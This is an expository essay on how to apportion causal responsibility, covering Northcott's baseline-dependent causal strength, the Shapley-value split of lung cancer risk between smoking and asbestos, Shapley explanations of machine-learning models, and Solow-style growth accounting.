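Suppose a single genetically modified plant received the expensive fertilizer and grew to 85 units. The strength of its fertilizer, compared with the average one, is 85 − 55 = 30. The strength of its breed, compared with the normal one, is 85 − 80 = 5. With these baselines, the fertilizer was the stronger cause.

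Northcott adds that breed could have the stronger effect with other baselines. That is true, but only with baselines from outside this table, such as a fertilizer almost as good as the expensive one. Within the table, switching fertilizer always changes the height by at least 30 units, while switching breed changes it by at most 10.

Many biologists nonetheless consider the question meaningless for a single plant, and Northcott suspects this is because they are imagining the complete absence of each cause. A plant with no genes would have no height, and neither would a plant with no environment, which he pictures in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* as stranded in interstellar space. Against that baseline, genes and environment each have a strength of 85, the plant's entire height, so neither can be stronger than the other.

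Northcott treats the particle the same way. Gravity's strength is 10 if the baseline is no gravity, but only about 8 if the baseline is gravity on the Moon, which is about a sixth as strong. On his account, physics seems simpler than biology only because everyone assumes a baseline of zero. Sober had concluded that different sciences apportion responsibility in different ways, but Northcott thinks one formula covers them all.

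The formula is most useful to someone deciding what to change. Northcott imagines a farmer whose plants are divided equally among the three breeds and the three fertilizers, with an average height of 50. With a given budget, the farmer can change either the mix of breeds or the mix of fertilizers.

| Change | New mix | Average height | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer, small upgrade | 40% expensive, 30% average, 30% cheap | 53 | 3 |
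| Fertilizer, large upgrade | 50% expensive, 25% average, 25% cheap | 57.5 | 7.5 |
| Breed, small upgrade | 2/3 modified, 1/6 normal, 1/6 old | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| Breed, large upgrade | all modified | 55 | 5 |

If the farmer can afford either the large fertilizer upgrade or the small breed upgrade, but not both, the farmer should buy fertilizer, which adds 7.5 units compared with 2.5. If the choice is between the small fertilizer upgrade and the large breed upgrade, the farmer should buy the new breed, which adds 5 units compared with 3. In an analysis of variance of the present crop, fertilizer accounts for 97 percent of the variation, regardless of which upgrades are available.

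Causes can also be compared when they interact. In another of Northcott's examples, a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant gets a yield of 4. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, but both together would lower it to 2. A farmer who can afford only one improvement should buy the new strain, which adds 4 rather than 2. An analysis of variance over all four combinations finds no effect of strain, because the old and new strains both average 5. But the new strain's average includes the yield from making both improvements, which this farmer can't afford.

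### Does a baseline give a share?

In *Comparing apples with oranges*, Northcott (2005) also rejects a condition he quotes from Sober, that causes "must be commensurable in the way they produce their effects". He argues that what matters is whether the causes have *separable* effects, meaning that at least one of them can produce some of the effect without the other.

In one of his examples, two bolts of lightning strike a pool of chemicals at the same moment. Neither has enough energy to start a certain reaction, but together they do. We can measure both bolts in the same unit, and one is larger, but neither deserves more credit for the reaction because both were necessary. Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, makes the same argument about Waterloo. If neither the British nor the Prussians could have defeated Napoleon alone, their causal strengths were equal, and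 would have been equal even if the British had brought ten times as many soldiers.

These examples show that a common currency isn't enough to make causes comparable. They don't refute Sober's condition, which, as quoted, is only that a common currency is necessary. A third example challenges the condition more seriously. Northcott calls his dog, which starts walking back to him, and at the same moment a gust of wind blows the dog in his direction. The call and the gust work in entirely different ways, but we can still ask which moved the dog further.

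Sober could answer that the dog's journey is made up of metres it walked and metres the wind carried it, and that these metres are the common currency, just as height particles would be. Northcott thinks height particles would help only because they would give genes and environment separable effects on the final height. If a common currency only has to make effects separable, the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to.

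Even when effects can be separated, they may not divide into shares, as Northcott's fictional example about earnings shows. In it, black workers earn 2 units without a college degree and 3 with one, while white workers earn 3 without and 7 with. For a white graduate, the degree and being white rather than black each make a difference of 4. These differences add up to 8, but the graduate earns only 7, which is just 5 more than a black worker without a degree. Northcott sees no contradiction, because he doesn't think there is a fixed total of causal credit to divide.

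That is a consistent position, but it means that his strengths are the differences each cause makes, not shares of the effect. They have to add up only when the causes are additive, and even then they add up to the gap between the actual plant and a baseline plant, not to the plant's whole height. The 85-unit plant is 35 units taller than a normal plant with average fertilizer, with 30 of those units due to the fertilizer and 5 to the breed. The fertilizer's share of that gap is 86 percent, or 75 percent if the baseline plant is of the old breed.

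Sober could accept all of these numbers and still deny that any of them is the amount the plant's genes contributed to its height. Northcott agrees that no single division is correct. They disagree about whether the particle is any different, and Sober has the better argument. Changing the baseline from no gravity to the Moon's gravity changes the difference that the Earth's gravity makes, but not how hard the Earth pulls on the particle. We can calculate that pull from the law of gravity without choosing a baseline, whereas no law tells us how many centimetres Jane's genes contributed.

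Northcott answers the complaint that causal strength depends on other individuals. In his view, measurements of other plants only stand in for what *this* plant would have done in other conditions, which is arguably a fact about this plant. We could say the same of Jane, who would have been 170 centimetres tall with genotype 1 and 180 with genotype 3. But even so, her genes made a difference of 0 compared with genotype 1 and −10 compared with genotype 3, and nothing about her determines which comparison to make.

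### Degrees of causation

Philosophers still disagree about whether one thing can be more of a cause of a particular event than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that it can't, and they count Northcott among their opponents. They discuss Carolina Sartorio's example in which several people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of one person's liquid pollutes the water, while almost all of another's evaporates. Baron and colleagues agree that the first person caused more pollution, but they deny that causing more pollution requires being more of a cause of it.

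This is close to Sober's view, since we can count litres of pollution, like bricks. Baron and colleagues use the writing of their own paper as an example of an effect without such a unit. Suppose one author had the idea but did little work, another spent the most hours on it, and a third wrote most of the words. If someone asks who contributed more, Baron and colleagues want to know what "more" refers to.

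Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no unique way to measure them. One map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors, and scientists who want to understand or change obesity rates in a particular place need some way to rank these factors. This is a good reason to measure how much difference each factor makes, but it doesn't show that there is a local fact about how much each one contributed. Illari and colleagues explicitly take no position on the metaphysics.

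They also cite psychological experiments in which people give one cause more credit than another, even when both were necessary. If winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, people give the six more credit. The table for this game is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the two events are equal if we compare each with its absence. But we can also compare each with another try. Given heads, a fresh roll would have won one time in six, so the six made a difference of 5/6. Given the six, a fresh toss would have won half the time, so heads made a difference of 1/2. People may be choosing a baseline of this kind without noticing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because when either of two events is enough and both happen, replacing one makes no difference, yet people give more credit to the more likely one.

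## Smoking and asbestos: dividing a joint risk, and the Shapley value

If a smoker who worked with asbestos develops lung cancer, a court may have to decide how much compensation the employer owes. It then needs a number for each cause, even if philosophers disagree about whether one cause of a single event can contribute more than another. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate these numbers. They use lung cancer risks that Hilt and colleagues reported in 1986 from a study of Telemark county, Norway.

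| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smoker** | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| **Smoker** | 0.95% | 4.51% |

### Why the fractions add up to 164 percent

Among 10,000 smokers who worked with asbestos, a risk of 4.51 percent means 451 cases of lung cancer. If they had never smoked, there would have been 67 cases, so removing smoking would have prevented 384, or 85 percent. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, there would have been 95 cases, so removing asbestos would have prevented 356, or 79 percent. Both calculations assume that the four groups in the table differed only in their exposures.

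Epidemiologists call these percentages *attributable fractions*. They add up to 164 percent because the many patients who needed both exposures to fall ill count towards both percentages. The five parts in Rothman's lighting example add up to 500 percent for the same reason. The sum is wrong only if it is read as the share of cases that removing both exposures would have prevented. Removing both would have prevented 439 cases, or 97 percent, leaving the 12 that would have occurred anyway.

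The shares of the risk assigned to smoking and asbestos depend heavily on which we count first. Together, the two exposures raise the risk from 0.12 to 4.51 percent, an excess of 4.39 percentage points. Smoking adds 0.83 points (19 percent of the excess) if we count it first and 3.84 points (87 percent) if we count it second. The interaction is 3.01 points, more than two thirds of the excess.

The order matters much less when we use logarithms. Smoking multiplies the risk by 7.9 among people who never worked with asbestos and by 6.7 among people who did, so its share is 57 percent if we count it first and 53 percent if we count it second. But a court, like the hospital deciding who gets the drug, is concerned with numbers of people, so the narrower range is not a reason to prefer logarithms.

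### Five types of patient

Luo and colleagues classify individuals by *causal type*, which specifies whether a person would develop cancer with neither exposure, with smoking alone, with asbestos alone and with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, everyone who has cancer after both exposures belongs to one of five types. The table shows how many of the 451 patients could belong to each type and the shares that Luo and colleagues give to smoking and asbestos.

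| Type of patient | Cases if none are "either enough" | Cases if 55 are "either enough" | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 301 | 356 | 50% | 50% |
| Either enough | 0 | 55 | 50% | 50% |
| Smoking only | 83 | 28 | 100% | 0% |
| Asbestos only | 55 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Always ill | 12 | 12 | 0% | 0% |

The four risks don't determine the exact number of each type. Smoking alone would have made 95 of these people ill, including the 12 who would have been ill anyway, so the other 83 are either "smoking only" or "either enough". By the same reasoning, 55 people are either "asbestos only" or "either enough". The overlap between these two groups could be anything from 0 to 55. To find it, we would have to see the same people live once as smokers without asbestos exposure and once as non-smokers with it.

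The overlap doesn't affect the result if we split cases equally whenever both exposures played a part. Each additional "either enough" patient means one fewer "smoking only" patient, one fewer "asbestos only" patient and one more who needed both. Each exposure loses one whole case and gains two halves, so its total stays the same. Smoking gets 83 + 301/2 = 233.5 cases, or 51.77 percent of the 451, and asbestos gets 55 + 301/2 = 205.5 cases, or 45.57 percent. The 12 patients who would have been ill anyway make up the remaining 2.66 percent, which Luo and colleagues assign to background factors such as genetic susceptibility.

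Luo and colleagues call the assumption "empirically supported" that neither exposure protects anyone, because each exposure raises the risk with or without the other. This evidence doesn't prove the assumption, since an exposure can raise the average risk while protecting a few people. The assumption is still reasonable for smoking and asbestos, which are both well-known carcinogens.

The figures also suggest that smoking and asbestos work together in causing the disease. In *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, Berzuini and Dawid (2013) use the example of two players who each try to knock over a pin to explain what it would mean for two causes to work separately. If the size of one player's ball has no effect on how well the other player throws, the chance that both pins stay up is the product of each player's chance of missing. Applied to Hilt's data, the same formula predicts a joint risk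 of about 1.5 percent, a third of the actual 4.51 percent. This is evidence about how the cancers arise, but it doesn't determine how to divide the cases that need both exposures.

### Other rules for dividing the cases

Those cases need not be split equally, and Luo and colleagues try three alternatives. One attributes part of every case to the patient's existing vulnerability, including 40 percent of each case that needed both exposures. Another assigns more blame to smoking. The third assigns more to asbestos, for situations where people consider an employer's negligence more blameworthy than a worker's smoking.

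| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
| More to background | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Harsher on smoking | 61.15–62.37% | 35.23–36.45% | 2.39% |
| Harsher on asbestos | 40.20–41.42% | 56.19–57.41% | 2.39% |

The last two rules give ranges because the unknown overlap no longer cancels out. It cancels only if a cause's shares for "both needed" and "either enough" have the same sum as its shares for "smoking only" and "asbestos only". Under the equal split, smoking's shares are 50 + 50 and 100 + 0, so the sums match. Under the rule that is harsher on asbestos, they are 40 + 30 and 80 + 0, which sum to 70 and 80 percent. Each additional "either enough" patient therefore reduces the number of cases assigned to smoking by a tenth of a case. With up to 55 such patients, the reduction is up to 5.5 cases, or 1.2 percent of the total.

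The missing information therefore changes smoking's share by about one percentage point, while the choice of rule changes it by almost 30. Under the rule that assigns more to smoking, the whole range for smoking's share lies above 50 percent, so Luo and colleagues say investigators can conclude that smoking bears primary responsibility. But the rule that assigns more to asbestos supports the opposite conclusion from the same data.

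The data matter more when one cause does most of its damage alone. Luo and colleagues also analysed an invented data set in which asbestos alone carries a risk of 4 percent and the other three risks stay the same. Asbestos gets a larger share than smoking under all four rules, and about 65 percent even under the rule that assigns the most to smoking.

### How courts have dealt with the problem

Courts can sometimes avoid dividing an illness between its causes. A common test is whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. If it did, more than half of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it, so the exposure was probably necessary for any one patient's illness. Asbestos multiplies a smoker's risk by 4.7, and smoking multiplies an asbestos worker's risk by 6.7. Both exposures pass the test, so a court cannot use it to divide the damages between them.

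The UK Supreme Court went further in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), which concerned someone who developed mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, after exposure both at work and in the general environment. According to Luo and colleagues, the exposure at work multiplied the risk by only about 1.18, so it was necessary for about 15 percent of such cases. If the two exposures were additive, 15 percent would also be its share under the equal-split rule. The court nevertheless assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work because it had "materially increased the risk". The ruling decided who should pay, and it doesn't imply that the environmental asbestos was harmless.

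American courts often divide damages. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* (1992) counted at least sixteen states that told courts to compare how much each party's conduct had contributed to the harm, either instead of comparing their fault or alongside it. One reason is that the maker of a defective product may be liable without having been at fault, so there is no fault to compare with the customer's carelessness.

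Strassfeld reports that many people consider it nonsense to rank causes that were all necessary. He thinks courts can make rough comparisons, but he doubts that anyone will find a precise method. Many of these courts also consider how badly each party behaved. An employer's percentage may then be high because the employer ignored safety rules, so it doesn't measure how many cancers the asbestos caused.

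### The Shapley value

The equal-split figures also follow from a general rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. He wanted to calculate how much each player in a game could expect to gain from cooperating with the others. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this amount as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

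To apply the rule to causes, we add them one at a time, record how much each one changes the outcome, and average the results over every possible order. If there are n causes, the Shapley value of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

The sum covers every set S of causes that doesn't include i. Here v(S) is the outcome when only the causes in S are present, and |S| is the number of causes in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i.

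With only two causes, i comes first in half the orders and second in the other half. In percentage points of risk, the Shapley values are

- Smoking: ½ × 0.83 + ½ × 3.84 = 2.335
- Asbestos: ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 3.56 = 2.055

These add up to the excess of 4.39 points. Dividing them by the full risk of 4.51 gives 51.77 and 45.57 percent, the same figures that Luo and colleagues obtained by sorting patients into types. Dividing them by the excess instead gives 53 and 47 percent.

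Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, gives the standard four:

- **Efficiency**: the values add up to the total.
- **Symmetry**: causes that always add the same amount as each other get the same value.
- **Null player**: a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity**: if the outcome is the sum of two others, each cause's value is the sum of its values for those two.

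Shapley's own list had only three, because it combined efficiency and the null player condition, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* explains.

These axioms leave only one answer for smoking and asbestos. The excess risk has three parts: 0.83 points present whenever someone smokes, 0.55 present whenever someone has worked with asbestos, and 3.01 that require both. Asbestos adds nothing to the first part, so smoking gets all of it, and asbestos gets all of the second part for the same reason. The two causes are interchangeable in the third part, so each gets half, or 1.505 points. Additivity lets us sum the parts, which gives smoking 0.83 + 1.505 = 2.335.

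Additivity also explains why this method agrees with the one based on types. The Shapley values of a two-by-two table for a single type of patient are the shares given by the equal-split rule. For example, a patient who needed both exposures has the table 0, 0, 0, 1, so each exposure gets half. A population's risk is the average of its members' risks, so by additivity its Shapley values are the averages of theirs.

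### What counts as one cause

The axioms determine a unique answer only after someone has listed the causes. The man who mixed the mortar and the man who laid the bricks each got half the credit for their wall. But if we count the bricklayer's same work as two necessary jobs, laying the bricks and finishing the joints, there are three causes. Whichever comes last completes the wall, and each comes last in a third of the orders, so the mixer's share falls to a third.

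Listing a cause twice can have the opposite effect. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider data in which one variable exactly copies another. Suppose a study records whether workers smoke and whether they buy cigarettes, and the two answers always match, so either one identifies a smoker. Asbestos then comes first in only a third of the orders, where it adds 0.55 points, and it adds 3.56 points in the rest. The Shapley value of asbestos rises to 2.56 points, which is 58 percent of the excess instead of 47.

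In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of a group stay together. If laying the bricks and finishing the joints form a group, both come before the mixing or both come after. The mixer again gets half the credit, and the two bricklaying jobs get a quarter each. Grouping the two questions about cigarettes likewise returns asbestos's share to 47 percent.

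This works well when it is obvious which causes belong together, as with a duplicated question. It is less obvious whether a child's diet, schooling and family income are three causes or a single cause called the environment.

### Baseline, scale and order

Smoking's share also depends on the baseline. Suppose we compare smoking with light smoking instead of with no smoking, and that light smokers have a risk of 0.5 percent without asbestos and 2.4 percent with it (both figures are invented). The excess risk is then 4.01 percentage points, of which ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 2.11 = 1.28 is attributed to smoking. Its share falls from 53 percent to 32 percent.

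People often use Shapley values to explain a machine-learning model's predictions, treating the model's inputs as the causes. Choosing a baseline is harder in this case because a model that predicts illness from blood pressure and other measurements usually can't make a prediction without a blood pressure. One solution is to substitute the blood pressure of a reference patient. Another is to average the model's predictions over all patients who match the patient in question on the measurements still included.

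*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compared these methods on a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model had access to ten measurements but used only three. Substituting reference values gave the seven unused measurements a value of zero, as one would hope. Averaging over matching patients gave them nonzero values, because an unused measurement can still carry information about the ones the model uses.

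When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of random noise to the data, averaging gave all ten measurements the same value. The noise had made each patient's value unique on every measurement, so any one measurement was enough to identify the patient, and whichever came first in an order got all the credit.

Each version of the Shapley value is still the only one that satisfies the axioms for its own definition of v, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that having so many versions makes its uniqueness "meaningless". But the axioms don't determine which definition to use. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend substituting reference values, which leaves the user to choose the reference patient.

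Changing the scale makes little difference to Hilt's data, where smoking's Shapley share is 53 percent on a percentage-point scale and 55 percent on a logarithmic one. It can matter more when the outcome is a yes-or-no decision. For example, suppose a bank starts an applicant's score at −3.5, adds 3 for a good income and 1 for savings, and approves the loan if the total is above zero. Income gets three quarters of the credit for the rise in the score, but approval required both income and savings, so each gets half the credit for the decision. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines the same issue in models whose result can be expressed as log-odds, a probability or a decision.

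An analyst may also have good reasons not to average over every order, such as knowing the causal order. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Frye, Feige and Rowat, drops the symmetry axiom so that the average can include only orders in which causes come before their effects. For instance, if flipping a switch sends current through a bulb, the switch comes first and gets all the credit for the light, because the current follows from it. The ordinary Shapley value would split the credit between the switch and the current.

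The results are very sensitive to what the analyst already knows about the causes. Kumar and colleagues see this as a significant limitation, but if we know that one cause produced the other, ignoring that would hardly improve the answer.

This approach doesn't help with smoking and asbestos, because Luo and colleagues assume that neither exposure affects the other. Adding the exposures in date order instead would be hard to justify, because smoking would get 19 percent of the excess for someone who started smoking before working with asbestos and 87 percent for someone who started afterwards, even if both people had the same four risks. Advertisers use a rule of this kind when they give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Luo and colleagues point out that this ignores earlier advertisements that made the customer more likely to respond to the last one.

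### Arguments for and against the Shapley value

Shapley values have the major advantage of always adding up to the whole, whereas attributable fractions may not. Hart notes the same problem in economics. If each member of a group receives the amount that would be lost without them, the payments generally don't add up to what the group produces.

Hart also describes a 1985 result by Young, who showed that additivity and the null player condition can be replaced with the requirement that a player's value depends only on what that player adds to each possible group. The Shapley value is therefore the only rule that divides the whole total, treats equivalent causes equally and bases each cause's share only on what it adds. This is a good argument for using it when people have to divide a cost or a reward and have no reason to favour anyone.

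But symmetry assumes there is no reason to favour one cause, which is often what is in dispute. Without symmetry, we could give smoking any fraction of the 3.01 points that require both exposures, and its share of the excess could be anywhere from 19 to 87 percent. Game theorists have studied such *weighted* Shapley values, and *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988) mentions families of rules that come from relaxing one assumption or another. Nothing in Hilt's data favours equal weights, so splitting the 3.01 points equally may be fair, but it doesn't show that smoking contributed half of the joint biological effect.

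Additivity is open to question too. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook's description of it as "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms on their list. Without it, we could divide the excess risk equally among all the causes that make any difference. Smoking and asbestos would then each get half, even if one was much more dangerous on its own. Additivity is easy to defend for risks, because a population's risk is an average over people, but harder to defend for a model's predictions, because there is often no reason to add the predictions of two models.

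Kumar and colleagues also object to how the Shapley value divides credit in models that multiply their inputs. Suppose a model multiplies two unrelated inputs that each average zero. If the inputs are 100 and 0.1, the prediction is 10, and the Shapley value gives each input 5, although one is a thousand times larger. But there is no factual basis for dividing credit between multiplied inputs, just as there is none for dividing it between the speed and angle of a cannon shot, so giving more credit to the larger input would be no better.

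The Shapley value can be a poor guide to what changing one cause would do, because that effect is only one of the amounts it averages. Keeping the 10,000 asbestos workers from smoking would have prevented 384 cases of cancer, but smoking's Shapley value corresponds to only 233.5. A health official who used the Shapley value to estimate the benefit of an anti-smoking campaign would underestimate it by about 150 cases.

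Shapley values can also give credit or blame to something that played no part in a decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the model's answer. It proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, irrelevant inputs can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

An irrelevant input can get a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a bank accepts everyone who has a job or has no debts, and that the four combinations of job and debts are equally common. Someone with a job and debts is accepted because of the job, and the debts are irrelevant. But the acceptance rate is 75 percent for all applicants and 50 percent for those with debts. If we learn about the debts first, they lower the chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points, and if we learn about the job first, the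 debts change nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the debts −12.5 points and the job +37.5.

Both numbers are correct. Together they account for the 25 points by which this applicant's chance exceeded the average applicant's, and debts do lower an applicant's chances in general. The numbers would mislead only someone who wanted to know what this particular decision depended on.

Shapley values can still be useful if people test them against something other than the axioms. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study AI models that answer questions about images. Such a model may answer that a banana is yellow even when the one in the picture isn't, because the text it learned from usually describes bananas as yellow. The paper estimates how far the words of a question and the parts of an image each push a model towards the answer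 it would give without the image, then combines these values into a score for how much the answer relies on language alone.

On a set of questions designed to expose this habit, nine models answered correctly 96 percent of the time in the tenth of cases with the lowest scores, but only 15 percent of the time in the tenth with the highest. A high score is therefore a good warning sign of a wrong answer. But the scores depend on what Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues chose to count as a cause, and different choices could have produced different scores for the same answers. They treated each piece of the question as a separate player but grouped small patches of the image into larger blocks, to keep the numbers of text and image players balanced. They also left the instruction on how to answer out of the calculation.

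## Capital and technology: dividing economic growth

Economists who divide a country's growth between capital and technology can follow both causes year by year, whereas a court that divides lung cancers between smoking and asbestos has only four risks and no data in between. The economists' method, *growth accounting*, divides the credit for a small amount of growth at a time and adds up the results. This removes some, but not all, of the order dependence.

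### How growth accounting works

The method starts from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce from its inputs:

Y = A × F(K, L).

Here Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours of work, and A is a multiplier that rises when the same capital and labour produce more. Over a short period,

growth of Y = growth of A + e_K × growth of K + e_L × growth of L,

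where e_K is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1 percent, and e_L is the same for labour. If e_K is one third and capital grows by 3 percent, capital contributes one percentage point.

Nobody can observe e_K and e_L directly. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, explains how the economist Robert Solow inferred them from prices. If firms compete, they keep renting machines until one more would add no more to output than its rent. The rent then equals the machine's marginal product, the extra output it produces. It follows that e_K equals capital's *income share*, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and e_L equals labour's. Subtracting the two inputs' contributions from output growth leaves the growth of *total factor productivity* (TFP), also called the Solow residual:

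TFP growth = growth of Y − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L,

where s_K and s_L are the income shares.

If firms have market power, prices exceed costs and the income shares no longer equal e_K and e_L. Robert Hall showed in 1988 that this biases the residual, and Hulten sees no way to avoid the problem with methods that rely on prices.

Economists usually also assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. Paying every input its marginal product then uses up all output, so the income shares add up to one. Hulten points out that Solow's derivation doesn't need this assumption. Economists need it when they can't measure the return on capital separately and treat whatever labour doesn't receive as capital's income.

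Hulten gives these official figures for American private business, in percent per year. The last column is TFP growth divided by output growth.

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | TFP | TFP's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 1973–1996 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11% |
| 1948–1996 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 35% |

The last row implies that capital's income share was about 35 percent. Capital therefore contributed about 1.3 of the 3.4 points, labour 0.9 and TFP 1.2.

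TFP's share is higher if we divide the growth of output per person, which leaves out growth that came from having more people. Hulten estimates that output per person grew by 2.3 percent a year in 1948–1996, and the same 1.2 points of TFP are 52 percent of that. The share can exceed 100 percent, like gravity's share when the electrical force points upwards. In the decade of the American Civil War, TFP grew by 0.7 percent a year and output per person by 0.4 percent, so TFP's share was 162 percent.

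### Solow's seven-eighths

In 1957 Solow applied this method to the private, non-farm American economy from 1909 to 1949. He needed time series for output per hour worked, capital per hour worked, and capital's share of income. He had no record of how much capital was idle, so he assumed that the idle fraction equalled the unemployment rate.

For each year, Solow multiplied the growth of capital per hour by capital's income share and subtracted the result from the growth of output per hour. He then linked the yearly residuals into an index of A, which rose from 1 in 1909 to 1.809 in 1949. Output per hour rose from 62.3 cents to 127.5 cents, in 1939 prices. Dividing 127.5 by 1.809 gives 70.5 cents, which is what an hour's work would have produced with the capital of 1949 and the technology of 1909. Solow therefore credited capital with about 8 of the 65 extra cents, or one eighth, and technical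 change with the rest.

Other economists had already found that output was growing much faster than inputs. Nelson (1994), in *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory*, lists five who reported this for the United States between 1952 and 1956. He thinks Solow's paper had more impact because it provided a formal theory, whereas the earlier authors had weighted inputs by their prices with little or no explicit justification.

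### What the residual contains

The residual, which Solow called technical change, includes everything the other terms leave out. Moses Abramovitz, one of the five economists on Nelson's list, called it a "measure of our ignorance". The share of the same growth credited to technology therefore depends on how economists measure the other terms. If workers become better educated, for instance, an economist who counts only their hours will credit the extra output to A, while one who weights those hours by wages, so that a graduate's hour counts as more labour than a school-leaver's, will credit it to labour.

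In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that with careful enough measurement the residual should disappear. They separated workers and capital goods by type, made several other corrections, and found almost no residual. Edward Denison, whose estimates of the residual were much higher, traced part of the difference to the years they had studied and part to their use of electricity consumption to estimate how intensively firms ran their machines. After he adjusted for both, their residual was far from zero.

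A study of the American electrical machinery industry by Ingmar Prucha and Ishaq Nadiri shows that technology may account for less than half of a residual. TFP in that industry grew by 1.99 percent a year from 1960 to 1980. They attributed 35 percent of this growth to technical innovation, 42 percent to economies of scale and 21 percent to the costs of adjusting inputs, which left 2 percent unexplained.

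The residual also leaves out some technology. Firms' research spending goes to scientists' wages and laboratory equipment, which the accounts already include under labour and capital. If research earned society no more than it earned the firms that paid for it, all of its benefit would appear under inputs and none in A.

### The dispute over Singapore

A dispute over several East Asian economies that had grown extremely fast also centred on measurement. Alwyn Young estimated in 1995 that very little of Singapore's growth came from TFP. *Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) reports estimates of TFP growth in four East Asian economies from 1966 to about 1990, ranging from 0.2 percent a year in Singapore to 2.6 percent in Taiwan. Singapore's output grew by about 8.7 percent a year in Young's data, so TFP accounted for only about 2 percent of that growth.

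Chang-Tai Hsieh checked these results by using the prices of inputs instead of their quantities. National income consists of rents and wages, so Y = RK + wL, where R is the rent on a unit of capital and w is the hourly wage. In growth rates, this becomes

growth of Y = s_K × (growth of R + growth of K) + s_L × (growth of w + growth of L).

Moving the quantities to the left gives

growth of Y − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L = s_K × growth of R + s_L × growth of w.

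The left side is TFP growth as Solow calculated it, and the right side is the average growth of rents and wages, weighted by income share. Wages can keep rising without rents falling only if the same inputs produce more.

Hsieh's method gave TFP growth of 2.2 percent a year for Singapore, while the ordinary method gave about zero. His estimate for Taiwan was also substantially higher than the ordinary one, but his estimates for Hong Kong and South Korea were close to the ordinary ones. If his figure for Singapore is right, TFP's share of growth there was about a quarter.

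The two sides of the equation must be equal if the data are consistent, so the disagreement came from the data. According to Singapore's national accounts, capital had grown so fast that the rent on it must have fallen sharply, but returns in financial markets had stayed fairly stable. Hsieh concluded that the official statistics overstated the growth of capital. Barro notes that, if this is right, Solow's formula also gives 2.2 percent once the slower growth of capital is put into it. Financial returns are only indirect evidence of what a factory earns, so they don't prove Hsieh right. But how much capital Singapore accumulated is a question of fact, unlike how to divide the credit for cancers that needed both smoking and asbestos.

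### Small steps and the path between them

Solow's seven-eighths also depends on whether he counts capital or technology first, a choice that better data would not remove. He divided 127.5 by 1.809, which counts capital first, at the technology of 1909. If we count technology first, it raises output per hour from 62.3 to 62.3 × 1.809 = 112.7 cents, and capital adds the last 14.8. Technical change then accounts for 77 percent of the increase instead of 87. If we measure the increase in logarithms, technical change accounts for 83 percent in either order.

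The order matters less when the changes are small. Suppose output is A × K and both start at 1. If each rises by a fraction h, output rises by 2h + h², where 2h is the sum of the separate effects and h² is the interaction. When both double, h is 1, so the interaction is 1 out of a total increase of 3. When both rise by 10 percent, it is 0.01 out of 0.21, or about 5 percent. When both rise by 1 percent, it is about half a percent. Halving h halves the separate effects but quarters the interaction, so if growth is divided into small enough steps, each step has almost no interaction to apportion.

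But we still have to add up the steps. In each step, the credit for A is its increase multiplied by the amount of capital at the time, so an improvement in technology gets more credit if it comes when capital is already plentiful. The table shows three paths by which A and K could both go from 1 to 2.

| Path | Credit to A | Credit to K |
|---|---|---|
| A rises first, then K | 1 | 2 |
| K rises first, then A | 2 | 1 |
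| A and K rise together | 1.5 | 1.5 |

On the last path, K averages 1.5 while A rises by 1, so A is credited with 1.5, which is also its Shapley value. All three paths have the same start and end points and use steps as small as we like, but A's share is one third, two thirds or one half, depending on the path.

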